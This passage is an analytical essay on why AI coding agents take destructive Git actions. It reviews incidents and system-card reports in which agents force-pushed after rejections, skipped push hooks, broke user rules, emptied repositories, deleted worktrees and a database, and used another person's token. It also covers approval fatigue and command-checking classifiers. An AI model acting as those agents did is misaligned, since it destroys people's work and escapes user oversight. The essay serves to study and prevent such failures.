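Adding `--force-if-includes` to `--force-with-lease` closes most of this gap. Git then also looks through the reflog of the local branch for a point at which the branch contained the remote's latest commit. In the example, the local `main` has only ever pointed to A and D, and neither contains C, so Git refuses even after a fetch. The outcomes for the example are these:

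| Command | Before any fetch | After `git fetch` alone | After merging C or rebasing onto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git push` | Refuses: `fetch first` | Refuses: `non-fast-forward` | Succeeds, keeps B and C |
| `git push --force` | Drops B and C | Drops B and C | Succeeds, keeps B and C |
| `git push --force-with-lease` | Refuses: `stale info` | Drops B and C | Succeeds, keeps B and C |
| `git push --force-with-lease --force-if-includes` | Refuses: `stale info` | Refuses: `remote ref updated since checkout` | Succeeds, keeps B and C |

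Once the agent has merged or rebased, a plain `git push` works, so the agent never has a good reason to force in this example. If the colleague pushes another commit after the agent's last fetch, `--force` drops that commit from the remote branch, while the other three commands fail.

The combined form can still drop commits from the remote, because Git searches the branch's past positions and counts a merge that the agent has since undone. If the agent merges C, finds that the tests fail, resets `main` to D and force-pushes, the reflog still lists the merge commit, so the check passes and the push drops B and C. `--force-if-includes` also does nothing without `--force-with-lease`, and a plain `--force` in the same command disables the lease check.

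A stricter alternative is to name the commit that the push may replace, as in `--force-with-lease=main:<commit>`. A background fetch can't affect this check, because Git compares the server's branch with that commit instead of with `origin/main`. This is also the only form of the option that the manual doesn't call experimental. The protection still depends on where the agent got the commit ID. If it copies the ID from `origin/main` just before pushing, the push can overwrite commits that were fetched but never incorporated into its work.

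None of these checks compares the contents of files, so even an ordinary push will publish a merge that kept only the agent's side.

### What agents have done after a rejection

The Karakun post contains the clearest account of an agent overriding a rejection. Claude had amended a commit, which replaces it with a new version, and pushed with `--force-with-lease`. Git refused with a stale-information error. Claude immediately retried with plain `--force`, without fetching or looking at the remote branch, and the push succeeded. Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit. Two weeks earlier, another session had emptied the `main` branches of two of the developer's repositories.

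The harmless result doesn't show that Claude judged the situation correctly. A `stale info` rejection can mean that somebody else has pushed. It can also mean that the clone has no record of the remote branch, in which case a force-push may not destroy any work. Claude could have run one `git fetch` to find out which it was, but it removed the check first.

In August 2025, a user reported in issue 5894 that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, had force-pushed after a rejected push. The push failed because the local and remote histories had diverged, and the agent ran `git push --force` without explaining the problem or asking for confirmation. The agent had amended a commit that was already on the server, but the user also mentioned a race with another commit, so the remote branch may have contained something other than the old version of the amended commit. The user said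 that commits could have been lost, but did not say that any were.

Each account comes from a single user, and neither involves a merge conflict. There is therefore better evidence that agents sometimes force-push after a rejected push than that they destroy colleagues' work by doing so.

*Cursor agent force-pushed despite explicit "ask for permission" rules*, a post by a user called xinbenlv, describes a force-push that followed a conflict. The user asked the agent, Claude running in Cursor, to update a series of dependent branches with a tool called Graphite and to resolve any conflicts. The agent resolved the conflict correctly, then ran `git push --force-with-lease --no-verify`, although the workspace rules required it to ask before every Git operation. The `--no-verify` option skips any checks the user has set up to run before a push. The user mentions no rejected push or lost work.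 A commenter on the post recalled that OpenCode, another coding agent, had tried to commit and force-push a change when asked only to look into a possible bug.

### When several agents push at once

*Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other* is the only one of these accounts in which commits disappeared from a shared branch. The developer, 孫昊, ran two agent sessions in parallel, both pushing to `main`. The second session's push overwrote the first session's commits, which contained four files and thirty minutes of work. The developer rebuilt the files from the first session's conversation, where the agent still had their contents, and says the recovery took less than five minutes.

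The post's explanation can't be right as written. It says that both sessions ran a fetch, a rebase and a plain `git push`, and that Git then overwrote the older commits without an error, but Git would have rejected the second push. Either the second session used a force option that the post doesn't mention, or the commits disappeared in some other way. The post also advertises a paid guide. Its claim that files went missing is reasonable to believe, but it is poor evidence of how that happened.

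*Give Every AI Agent Its Own Git Worktree* describes a morning in which the author ran five Claude Code agents and had three Git collisions. One collision mixed the commits of two unrelated tasks on one branch, and fixing it required a force push, which the author explicitly approved. No work was lost, but the episode took an hour of the author's time.

Agents can overwrite one another's files without pushing anything. In the Cursor report *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, the lost files included the project's rules for AI agents, which nobody had committed. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with and without subagents on 354 tasks and lists problems with shared files and merging as one of four main categories of failure. This supports the general claim that parallel agents interfere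 with each other, but it provides little evidence about force pushes.

The usual remedy is to give each agent its own branch and its own worktree, an extra folder attached to the same repository. Two agents that push to different branches can't overwrite each other's commits, but someone still has to merge the branches. Lyu and colleagues point out that Git merges line by line, so it can combine two agents' changes without a conflict and produce code that doesn't compile.

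### When a force push is the right step

An agent that treated every force push as a mistake couldn't do some routine work. Suppose the user has already pushed commit D to a personal branch called `timeout` and asks the agent to rebase the branch onto the latest `main`. The rebase replaces D with D′.

```
remote timeout:    A---D
local timeout:     A---B---C---D′
```

The rebased commit D′ isn't a descendant of D, so Git rejects the push. The usual advice to run `git pull` doesn't help here, because a pull that merges would bring D back alongside D′. The history would then contain the same change twice, and the two versions might conflict. To update the remote branch to the rebased history, the agent has to force-push.

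Developers often force-push. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) reconstructs force pushes from a public archive of GitHub activity by looking for pushes that don't start where the previous one ended. It counts about 166.7 million across 19.9 million repositories, although gaps in the archive can also look like force pushes. Branches with at least one force push had 6.6 on average. We would expect this if many of the force pushes came from people tidying up their own branches, but the count doesn't show who owned the branches or whether anyone lost work.

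So the Cursor agent had a point when it told xinbenlv that a force push is expected after a rebase. But that is true of any branch that has already been pushed, even if a colleague has since added a commit to it. To know that this push was safe, the agent needed facts about the branch itself, such as whether anyone else had pushed to it.

The agent needed to know which commits the push would drop. After a `git fetch`, `git log timeout..origin/timeout` lists the commits that are on the remote branch but not the local one. In the example it should list only D. If it also lists a commit E, somebody has added work since the last push, and the agent has to bring E into the local branch before force-pushing.

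The agent must also confirm that the new history replaces everything on the list. `git range-diff` compares the old and new versions of a series of commits and would show whether D′ still contains all of D's change, since resolving a conflict during the rebase can alter or remove part of it. The author's name on a commit is weak evidence that the commit is safe to drop, because several agents may be working under one person's account. The Karakun author notes that when an agent pushes with his credentials, the server identifies only him.

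The agent still can't tell from Git whether anyone else has started to build on D. The manual allows a forced push of an amended commit only if the sender is certain that nobody has fetched the old one and begun working from it. It describes `git push --force` as "reserved for a case where you do mean to lose history". A fetch leaves no trace in the repository that other users can see. The agent could look for other branches or pull requests that contain D, but it can't see a colleague's unpushed work. Often only the user knows whether the branch is private.

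If the user confirms that it is, the agent should run `git push --force-with-lease=timeout:<D> origin timeout`, where `<D>` is the identifier of D, the commit it inspected. Git will then refuse the push if anyone has pushed to the branch since the inspection.

An agent that can't tell whether a force-push is safe can push its work to a new branch instead, for example with `git push origin timeout:timeout-rebased`. This doesn't require force and leaves the old branch unchanged. The drawback is an extra branch, and someone may have to move an open pull request to it.

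## Why agents take the destructive step

In most of the cases so far, the agent could have used a safer command with little extra effort. `git stash` clears the way for a merge as quickly as `git reset --hard`, and a single `git fetch` after the rejected push would have shown Claude which commits a force-push would overwrite. There are several explanations for why agents choose the destructive command anyway, but only some have direct evidence. More than one may apply to the same incident.

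Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature that lets a second model approve or block the agent's commands, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by deleting something it judged to be in the way.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance because it takes a shared branch for its own.
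- Prompt injection: instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, web page or command output redirect the agent.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

Overeager behaviour and honest mistakes fit the Git cases. None of the users reported finding planted instructions. The hint in `git status` that mentions `git restore` may steer an agent, but it is Git's ordinary advice, not an attack. The cases can also be explained without a hidden goal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (its published report on the model's testing) describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, which found no clear case of a deceptive or very surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task. This is a company's judgment of its own model, but *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on checking agents' commands before they take effect, uses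 a similar list: mistakes, actions beyond the user's intent, and untrusted content.

Overeagerness is hard to tell from an honest mistake because the two differ in what the agent believed. A hard reset over the user's edits is overeager if the agent knew whose edits they were and a mistake if it didn't, but the command looks the same in the log. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches on the remote. Anthropic attributes this to both a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness.

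### Treating the error as an obstacle

Anthropic and OpenAI both emphasise the agent's persistence in finishing the task. This explanation assumes that the agent treats a refused merge or push like any other error to fix, and that the task looks equally complete whether or not the user's edits survive. In the example project, a hard reset followed by a merge does leave `main` up to date.

The Opus 4.6 card describes one Git incident from internal trial use. The model "took aggressive action in a git repository", incidentally destroying the user's existing changes. Anthropic doesn't say which command it ran or whether anything was blocking it. The incidents listed beside it are clearer. In one, the model had to open a pull request but wasn't logged in to GitHub, so it searched for an access token, found one that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. In another, it thought a process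 it had started was broken, so it shut down all the user's processes on that system.

Anthropic then tested this behaviour by giving the model impossible tasks in a graphical interface. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 often worked around the missing piece without asking, even when its instructions discouraged this. When told to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. These results may not carry over to Git on the command line. Anthropic found the same model more cautious than its predecessor in separate coding scenarios, which included force pushes over teammates' work and resets with uncommitted changes.

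In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that the model takes destructive actions when it tries to "bulldoze through" an obstacle instead of stopping to ask the user. Its examples include force-pushing over another developer's branch and skipping Git's hooks. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but in the card for Claude Mythos 5 it writes that the model still sometimes takes such actions to further a user's goals.

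OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes misbehaviour in coding partly to overeagerness and partly to the model's assumption that whatever the user hasn't clearly prohibited is allowed. In one incident, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them under the names given, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might have been lost.

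OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt stresses persistence. This is some evidence that persistence is a cause, because people can change the prompt and see whether the behavior changes. However, OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison and reports that the model is about as good as its predecessor at completing tasks without overwriting users' edits.

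A drive to finish the task explains why the agent doesn't stop, but not why it picks the command that deletes the edits, since `git stash` removes the obstacle just as well. The agent must also give the edits little weight or not know that they matter. In some cases there was no obstacle. One Cursor user, for example, had asked only for the right syntax to help a colleague.

### Mistaking the user's work for its own

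Git does not record who made uncommitted edits, so `git status` lists `report.py` as modified whether the user or the agent changed it. An agent that has worked in the folder for an hour may therefore assume that an unfamiliar edit is left over from one of its own failed attempts and discard it.

Anthropic's list includes this error for branches, and the company says it has examples of honest mistakes from internal testing. In the closest example it describes, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. In OpenAI's incident, the agent similarly guessed which virtual machines the user meant. Neither is an example of an agent mistaking a person's unsaved work for its own.

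For uncommitted edits, the explanation that the agent mistakes the user's work for its own is conjecture. None of the user reports quotes direct evidence for it, which would be a message written before the reset in which the agent calls the edits its own. The agent can also check which edits are its own, because the conversation normally contains the edits it has made, and anything else in `git status` came from somewhere else. The case of the lost bibliography entries also counts against the explanation. That user had just named the files and told the agent not to commit them. The agent may have misunderstood this as a request to take the files off the list of changes, but that would be a mistake about the request, not about who had made the edits.

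### Acting without looking

A third possibility is that the agent never sees what it is about to destroy. This explanation holds only if the agent could have seen the danger with little effort and would have acted differently if it had looked.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, provides some evidence from a manual review of runs that agents tend to act before they have read the relevant parts of the repository. On tasks that involved the system rather than the code, the highest measured rate of damage to the environment's integrity was 53% of runs. This damage included running `git checkout` and installing dependencies, though installing a package is much less serious than discarding an edit.

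The most detailed public example is an incident described on the Karakun blog, in which Claude emptied the `main` branches of two repositories. The developer was running Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode and had asked for a script to clean up a YAML build configuration file. The script had a bug that made it write invalid YAML. Claude wrote a test that should have caught the bug, but the test imported the script, which ran as soon as it was imported. The script cloned the two repositories, wrote the broken files, committed them and pushed them to both `main` branches.

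After a build failed, Claude tried to undo the commits, working in a shallow clone that contained only the latest commit. It ran `git revert --no-commit HEAD`, committed the result and pushed it. This deleted 151 files from one branch and 723 from the other.

The revert removed everything because a commit records the whole project rather than a change. To undo commit H, Git compares H with the previous commit, P, and applies the difference in reverse.

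```
full clone       P---H     H compared with P: one file differs
                           revert restores that file

shallow clone        H     H compared with nothing: every file is new
                           revert deletes every file
```

The shallow clone didn't contain P, so Git treated H as the project's first commit. Git acted as if H had added every file and staged them all for deletion.

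The `--no-commit` option makes Git stop before it commits, so someone can check the result. Claude didn't run `git diff --cached --stat`, which lists every staged file and would have shown 151 deletions in one repository and 723 in the other, instead of the build configuration change Claude expected. Running `git log` earlier would also have worked, because it shows a single commit in a shallow clone of this kind, which is a reason not to revert that commit.

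The agent never encountered a merge conflict or a rejected push. The deletion commits built on the commits already on the server, so Git accepted them as ordinary pushes. For the same reason, the old history was still there, and Claude restored both repositories from full clones. One of the deletion commits had already started a deployment to the developer's live website, but the build failed, so the hosting service kept the previous version online.

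Failing to check explains both parts of this incident better than the alternatives do. Claude was right about who owned the repositories, and although the broken build may have added some urgency, checking takes only seconds. *Shall We Approve?* also warns that scripts may do more than their names or the text of the command suggest, as a test that pushes to `main` does.

The developer later replayed the task five times against throwaway repositories, with no rules about Git in the agent's instructions. Each time, the agent wrote the script so that importing it couldn't run it, and checked the output before committing. Five clean runs in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the agent made the original mistake in half of its attempts, but about a third of the time if it made the mistake in one attempt out of five. The replays are therefore weak evidence that the mistake isn't the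 agent's usual behaviour, and they can't distinguish a rate of 20% from zero. They also didn't test the more destructive step, because no broken file reached `main` and the agent had nothing to revert.

The main objection is that "it didn't look" describes the accident without explaining why the agent looked in five replays but not on the day. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview offers a partial answer. Anthropic took real Claude Code sessions that had ended in a destructive action, cut each one off just before that action, and had an early version of the model continue. Destructive actions were less likely when the model first wrote out some reasoning.

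The researchers then steered the model, which means adding a pattern to its internal activity while it runs. Patterns associated with being "cautious", "analytical" or a "perfectionist" led to more reasoning and fewer destructive actions. Patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed led to less reasoning and more destructive actions. This is better evidence of cause than any user's report, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the result. However, the finding concerns reasoning before acting, and an agent can reason at length without running `git status` to check for uncommitted work.

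Some of the same research suggests that a lack of information isn't always the problem. During destructive actions, Anthropic often found activity in parts of the model that represent unsafe or rule-breaking behaviour, which it takes as a sign of "some degree of awareness". It draws a similar conclusion about Mythos 5. If that is right, those cases were not honest mistakes, and showing the agent another list of files might not have stopped it. However, when the researchers strongly amplified a pattern for unsafe code in one session, the model refused to continue, so the weaker activity seen in normal use may not amount to a judgment that the action is forbidden.

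### Losing track of instructions in a long session

When an agent breaks a user's rule against destructive commands, the user often supposes that it forgot the rule. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary. An early instruction could be missing from the summary, or have less influence once hundreds of commands follow it.

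In several of the reports, the agent broke a rule the user had set. The Hacker News commenter had prohibited the stash, the user in issue 22638 had prohibited `git stash drop`, and xinbenlv's rules required the agent to ask before any Git operation. That the agents forgot these rules is conjecture, because none of the accounts shows that the rule had dropped out of the conversation or compares a long session with a short one. OpenAI advises users to supervise GPT-5.6 particularly over long runs, but a long run also gives an agent more opportunities to do something destructive, even if it remembers every rule.

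Some evidence suggests that forgetting is not the general explanation. Harnesses usually give the agent a project's full rules file on every turn, as the Karakun developer notes. He tested a rule requiring the agent to submit changes to `main` as pull requests. When he told the agent that production was down and the team was blocked, it pushed a fix straight to `main` in 2 of 7 runs. According to him, the agent had read the rule and decided that the emergency justified an exception. All the fixes were correct. Seven runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can break a rule that is still in its context. Opus 4.6 also did this in Anthropic's impossible tasks, where the discouraging instruction was in the system prompt.

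Forgetting is more plausible for something the user mentioned once in conversation, such as "leave `report.py` alone, I'm still working on it", because a summary might omit it.

### Repeating blunt advice from people

Language models learn Git from human-written text, some of which recommends destructive commands. Git's manual, for example, recommends one for a conflicted pull. An agent that has learned `git reset --hard` as the standard response to a conflict might use it even when the folder contains the user's edits.

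No one has traced a case of lost work to such a passage, so this too is conjecture. Anthropic came fairly close to testing it in one experiment. It took sessions in which the finished Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the finished model and its base model continue them. The base model had learned from the original body of text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. Overeager behaviour was much more common in the finished model than in the base model, while destructive actions were slightly less common.

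The tendency to destroy things was therefore present before the company trained the model to complete tasks for users. That fits the idea that the tendency comes from human writing, and it counts against any version of the obstacle explanation that attributes it to assistant training. However, Anthropic warns that the base model may only have been continuing in the style of the session it was given, which came from a model that was about to do something destructive. A text search of the later training data also found examples that directly reinforced some unwanted behaviours, which would mean those behaviours come from the developer's training data and not from old advice on the web.

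The explanation also does not easily account for the many warnings about `--hard` and recommendations to stash first in human writing about Git. If agents only repeated what people write, they should repeat those too. Defending the explanation would require showing that advice to use destructive commands is more common, or that agents are more likely to follow it right after an error message appears.

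### What an agent's confession is worth

After a loss, users often ask the agent why it acted as it did. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession, as quoted in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, includes a rule against force pushes and hard resets, although the deletion involved no Git command.

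A confession of this kind is new text that the model writes in answer to an accusing question. The model can draw on the conversation, but it has no separate record of what led it to issue the command. A plausible account of recklessness would fit the conversation equally well whether the cause was haste, a wrong belief or a misread instruction. Similarly, Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the model that approves commands in auto mode because the agent might write persuasive rationalisations, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. An apology that admits to more than happened is just as unreliable.

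Parts of a confession can still be useful if they can be checked. Claude told the Karakun developer that its revert had staged the deletion of every file, and the commits confirm it. The PocketOS confession is also some evidence that the agent had not forgotten its rules. Crane says the rules the agent recited match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules, so it could evidently still produce them shortly after breaking them.

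### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A single incident can't show why an agent took a destructive step, partly because the same situation doesn't always lead to the same action. When Anthropic let its models continue from just before a real destructive action, the models took a destructive action less than half the time. To compare explanations, researchers have to run the same situation many times, changing one factor.

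*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also contains the only copy of some passwords. Each task comes in two versions that are identical except that one includes a passage stating what the user has authorised. Removing that passage raised the share of Claude Code runs with out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1% in one set of pairs. In a Git experiment, a prompt that spells out which edits are off limits may therefore hide the behaviour under study.

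In the example project, the user has an unfinished edit to `report.py`, and the agent's task is to bring `main` up to date.

| Explanation | What differs between the two versions | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The error is an obstacle | Whether the colleague's commits also change `report.py`, so that the merge refuses to start | Edits disappear mainly when the merge refuses |
| The agent takes the edits for its own | Whether the harness states who made each edit | Edits marked as the user's survive more often |
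| The agent doesn't look | Whether the harness lists the affected files just before a destructive command runs | The agent stops when it sees the list |
| The agent loses track of instructions | Whether the user's rule comes just before the merge or hundreds of steps earlier | The agent breaks the early rule more often |
| The agent repeats human advice | Whether the commands have their usual names or invented ones with the same effects and documentation | Destructive choices become rarer under the invented names |

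Some of these comparisons need a third version. Listing the affected files informs the agent but also interrupts it, and Anthropic's steering results suggest that a pause for thought might be enough. Interrupting the agent with an uninformative message would separate the two effects. A label that attributes an edit to the user may also make the edit seem important, so another version should mark the edit as important without attributing it to anyone. Results with invented command names are the hardest to interpret, because an agent that doesn't recognise a command may read its documentation more carefully.

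The Karakun revert would make a good test of whether agents check their staged changes before committing. Researchers could give an agent a shallow clone with a broken latest commit, ask it to undo that commit, and count how often it commits the deletion of the whole project. In a second version, the harness would print `git diff --cached --stat` before every commit.

The harness has to stay the same within each comparison. Qu and colleagues ran the same models in different harnesses and found out-of-scope actions in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, and in 5.4 to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Changing the harness had a larger effect than changing the model, so an explanation based only on the model leaves out much of what determines whether a destructive command runs.

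The experiments would also need far more than five replays. To detect a fall in the rate of lost edits from 15% to 5% with reasonable reliability, researchers would need about 140 runs of each version. Anthropic's method of starting just before the destructive action shortens each run, because the model has to produce only the next step. But when Anthropic compared two of its models this way, the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original sessions, so researchers would need to collect sessions from each model they want to study.

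## What counts as permission to discard work

An agent that discards work can usually point to something the user said or clicked, but whether that was permission depends on what the user agreed to. A user can request a result, such as an up-to-date `main`, or agree to a method, such as a hard reset. Agreeing that particular work may be lost, such as the unfinished edit to `report.py`, is different from both.

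None of these implies another. Someone who asks for an up-to-date `main` may never have heard of a hard reset, and someone who agrees to a hard reset may have forgotten that `report.py` contains two hours of uncommitted work. Consent to a loss is the hardest to obtain, because the user has to know what will disappear and be entitled to give it up. In the example project, the edit to `report.py` is the user's own, but commits B and C belong to the colleague, who hasn't agreed to lose them even if the user answers "yes, force-push".

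The same operation can therefore be acceptable in one conversation and forbidden in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from fifty scenarios that keep the operation fixed and change only the evidence of authorisation, such as whether a delegation is still active. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions independently and all agreed on 186 of them. So people mostly agree on what is allowed when the policy and the grants are written down, but users of coding agents rarely write them down and instead type a few words.

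### Four requests

An agent at Anthropic deleted branches on the remote after a user asked it to "clean up old branches." The user had asked for a result and left both the method and the choice of branches to the agent. Anthropic adds that the user may have meant only local branches. Some of the remote branches could also have been colleagues' work, and the user could not have consented on their behalf, even after seeing a list of the branches.

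"Clean up the PR" is a less clear case. Anthropic gives it as a request that doesn't authorise a force push, because it doesn't name one. Many developers would disagree, because tidying a pull request often means combining its commits, and publishing rewritten commits requires a force push. A user who knows Git has arguably agreed to the force push by asking for the cleanup, but they haven't agreed to lose a commit that a reviewer added to the branch an hour earlier. An agent can check for such a commit by running a fetch.

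Suppose next that the user of the example project says "reset the branch". Git has a `reset` command, so this sounds like a specific method, but it could mean moving `main` to the remote version, undoing the last commit or clearing the folder. Resetting with `--hard` would discard the edit to `report.py`, while `--keep` would preserve it. Even a user who types `git reset --hard origin/main` has consented to losing the edit only if they remember it is there. Git wouldn't prompt for confirmation, and an experienced user may resent an agent that does, but the agent could stash the edit before running exactly what the user typed.

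The fourth request is a reply to an offer from the agent. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes building up about 30 worktrees, several with uncommitted work, while using Claude Code at Mergify, a software company. One worktree's folder was already gone from the disk, but Git still listed `main` as checked out there and wouldn't let him switch to it. He asked Claude to remove that worktree. Claude did so with `--force`, then offered to "clean up and remove the ones you don't need anymore". He answered, "Yeah go ahead." Claude ran a loop that removed every worktree in the folder with `--force`, deleting all 29 along with their uncommitted changes.

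The incident involved no merge conflict or rejected push, and nothing was blocking the agent by then. Git won't remove a worktree with uncommitted changes without `--force`, so by using that flag the agent skipped the only check that would have separated the stale worktrees from the live ones.

Gaubert writes that the agent took his words literally and that he was the one who hadn't meant what he said. This is too generous to the agent. The offer covered only worktrees he no longer needed, so his yes, taken literally, didn't cover the ones with unfinished work. The agent couldn't know which those were without looking or asking, and it did neither.

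Gaubert did agree a second time, however. Claude Code displays a command before running it, and he had been approving commands without reading them because the agent had been reliable for weeks. The loop and the flag were on his screen, so he had formally consented to the method, but the screen didn't list the files that would be lost. This is the simplest of the four cases because all the work was his own, so a list of the worktrees with uncommitted changes would have been enough for him to decide.

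### Written rules

Developers try to settle such questions in advance by giving the agent rules. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) prints the whole prompt of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The prompt includes the line "Resolve merge conflicts rather than discarding changes" and a warning that unfamiliar files may be the user's unfinished work. Force pushes and hard resets need an explicit request, and an approval holds only for "the scope specified, not beyond", so permission for one force push doesn't extend to the next.

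The requirement of an explicit request restricts which commands the agent may run, so it would not protect a user who asks for a hard reset after forgetting about an edit to `report.py`. The line about merge conflicts comes closer to protecting the work itself, but an agent could keep only its own side of `settings.py` and still claim to have resolved the conflict. The prompt also shows only what a developer tells the model, and few experiments have tested how far models comply.

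In a small test by a Karakun developer, an agent with no Git rules pushed a routine change straight to `main`. With a pull-request rule, it made a branch instead. When he staged an emergency and ordered an immediate fix, the agent broke the rule in 2 of 7 runs, each time with a correct revert that it had verified.

These two pushes were arguably not errors. The order to fix the problem immediately was more recent and more specific than the standing rule, and an on-call engineer might have done the same. A revert adds a commit without removing any from the history, so nobody lost work.

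But the user had ruled out direct pushes and made no exception for emergencies. In the other five runs, the agent followed the rule under the same pressure. The revert that emptied the developer's two repositories was also a direct push meant to repair a broken build. The agent had no more doubt about that push than about the two good ones, so a rule that allowed exceptions whenever the agent felt sure would not have stopped it. So although the code in the two pushes was correct, they went beyond what the user had permitted. How often this happens is unknown, since two in seven runs is compatible with any true rate from about 4% to 71%.

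Agents in a later test interpreted their permission more narrowly. The developer had installed a check that blocks pushes by agents, with an override that only he was supposed to use. The agent never used the override in twelve more emergency runs, even though in some of them the developer had written that he was on a flight, that the agent had his full authority and that it should not wait for him. One agent replied that this authority did not seem to cover "the one control designed to survive it". This too is only a hint, because an agent with a 20% chance of using the override in each run would still have about a 7% chance of never using it in twelve runs.

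In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran a larger test of a 278-word rules file, depositing the hypotheses and analysis code in advance. With permission prompts switched off, three agents faced four kinds of temptation, including a destructive shortcut in a mock web service. They rarely attempted anything forbidden, with or without the file. In 90 steps behind a filter that blocked forbidden requests, there were 3 attempts without the file and 2 with it, all by OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. An error in the run script put both groups behind the filter in most of the tests, so the experiment couldn't isolate the file's effect. Dhuri concludes that the file "acted as advice". None of the temptations involved Git.

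The clearest result came from an unintended clash between two rules in the file on these tasks. One required the agent to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, and the other required it to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The Karakun agent faced a similar clash between a standing rule and an urgent task. In both experiments, the person who wrote the rule had not said which instruction should take priority.

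### Approving commands one at a time

The traditional alternative to rules is to ask the user before each command. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%. Most of the commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive.

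An experiment in the August post is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes without reading. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

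Claude Code's auto mode, which leaves approval to a second model, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so asking them as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

The paid testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer with a valuable repository could well be more careful. The difference may not matter much, since Gaubert had 29 worktrees to lose and also approved without reading. Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, published the figures in the post that announced auto mode as the default for most of its plans. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is the better solution, but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands run.

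The post's second comparison is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as severe if it was at least about as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, a model graded the sessions, and the rate among flagged sessions is weak evidence of the rate among all sessions.

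Attention is only part of the problem, because the text of a command often doesn't show what it will destroy. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete a project's build products and compile it again. In one workspace the project's build file deletes only the `build/` folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the Git history. The command is the same in both, so an approver can't tell from reading it which loss they are agreeing to.

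The paper proposes running the command first in a copy of the workspace and showing the approver, here another language model, what changed. On a benchmark with the harm hidden inside such tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with this method, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with existing approvers. The system blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. A method of this kind could show that a hard reset would remove an edit to `report.py`. It can't test a force push this way, because the copy has no network access and nobody could roll back a change to the server.

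The names of approval settings can also mislead users. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and worked out who has to take part in each. In Codex's "Ask for approval" setting, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes (46.7%) required the user as well as the agent. The agent could bring about the rest alone. These proportions depend on which outcomes the researchers listed, but a user who has chosen this setting can't assume that nothing has happened just because the agent hasn't asked for approval.

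### Leaving the decision to a classifier

Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). For many users, what counts as their consent therefore now depends on the classifier.

In the version that Anthropic described in March, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. A fast first stage gave a yes or no, and a second stage reasoned about whatever the first had flagged. Anthropic designed the classifier to interpret permission conservatively. Whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the default rules from the program at its release, which required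 the classifier to block force pushes, deletions of remote branches and direct pushes to `main`.

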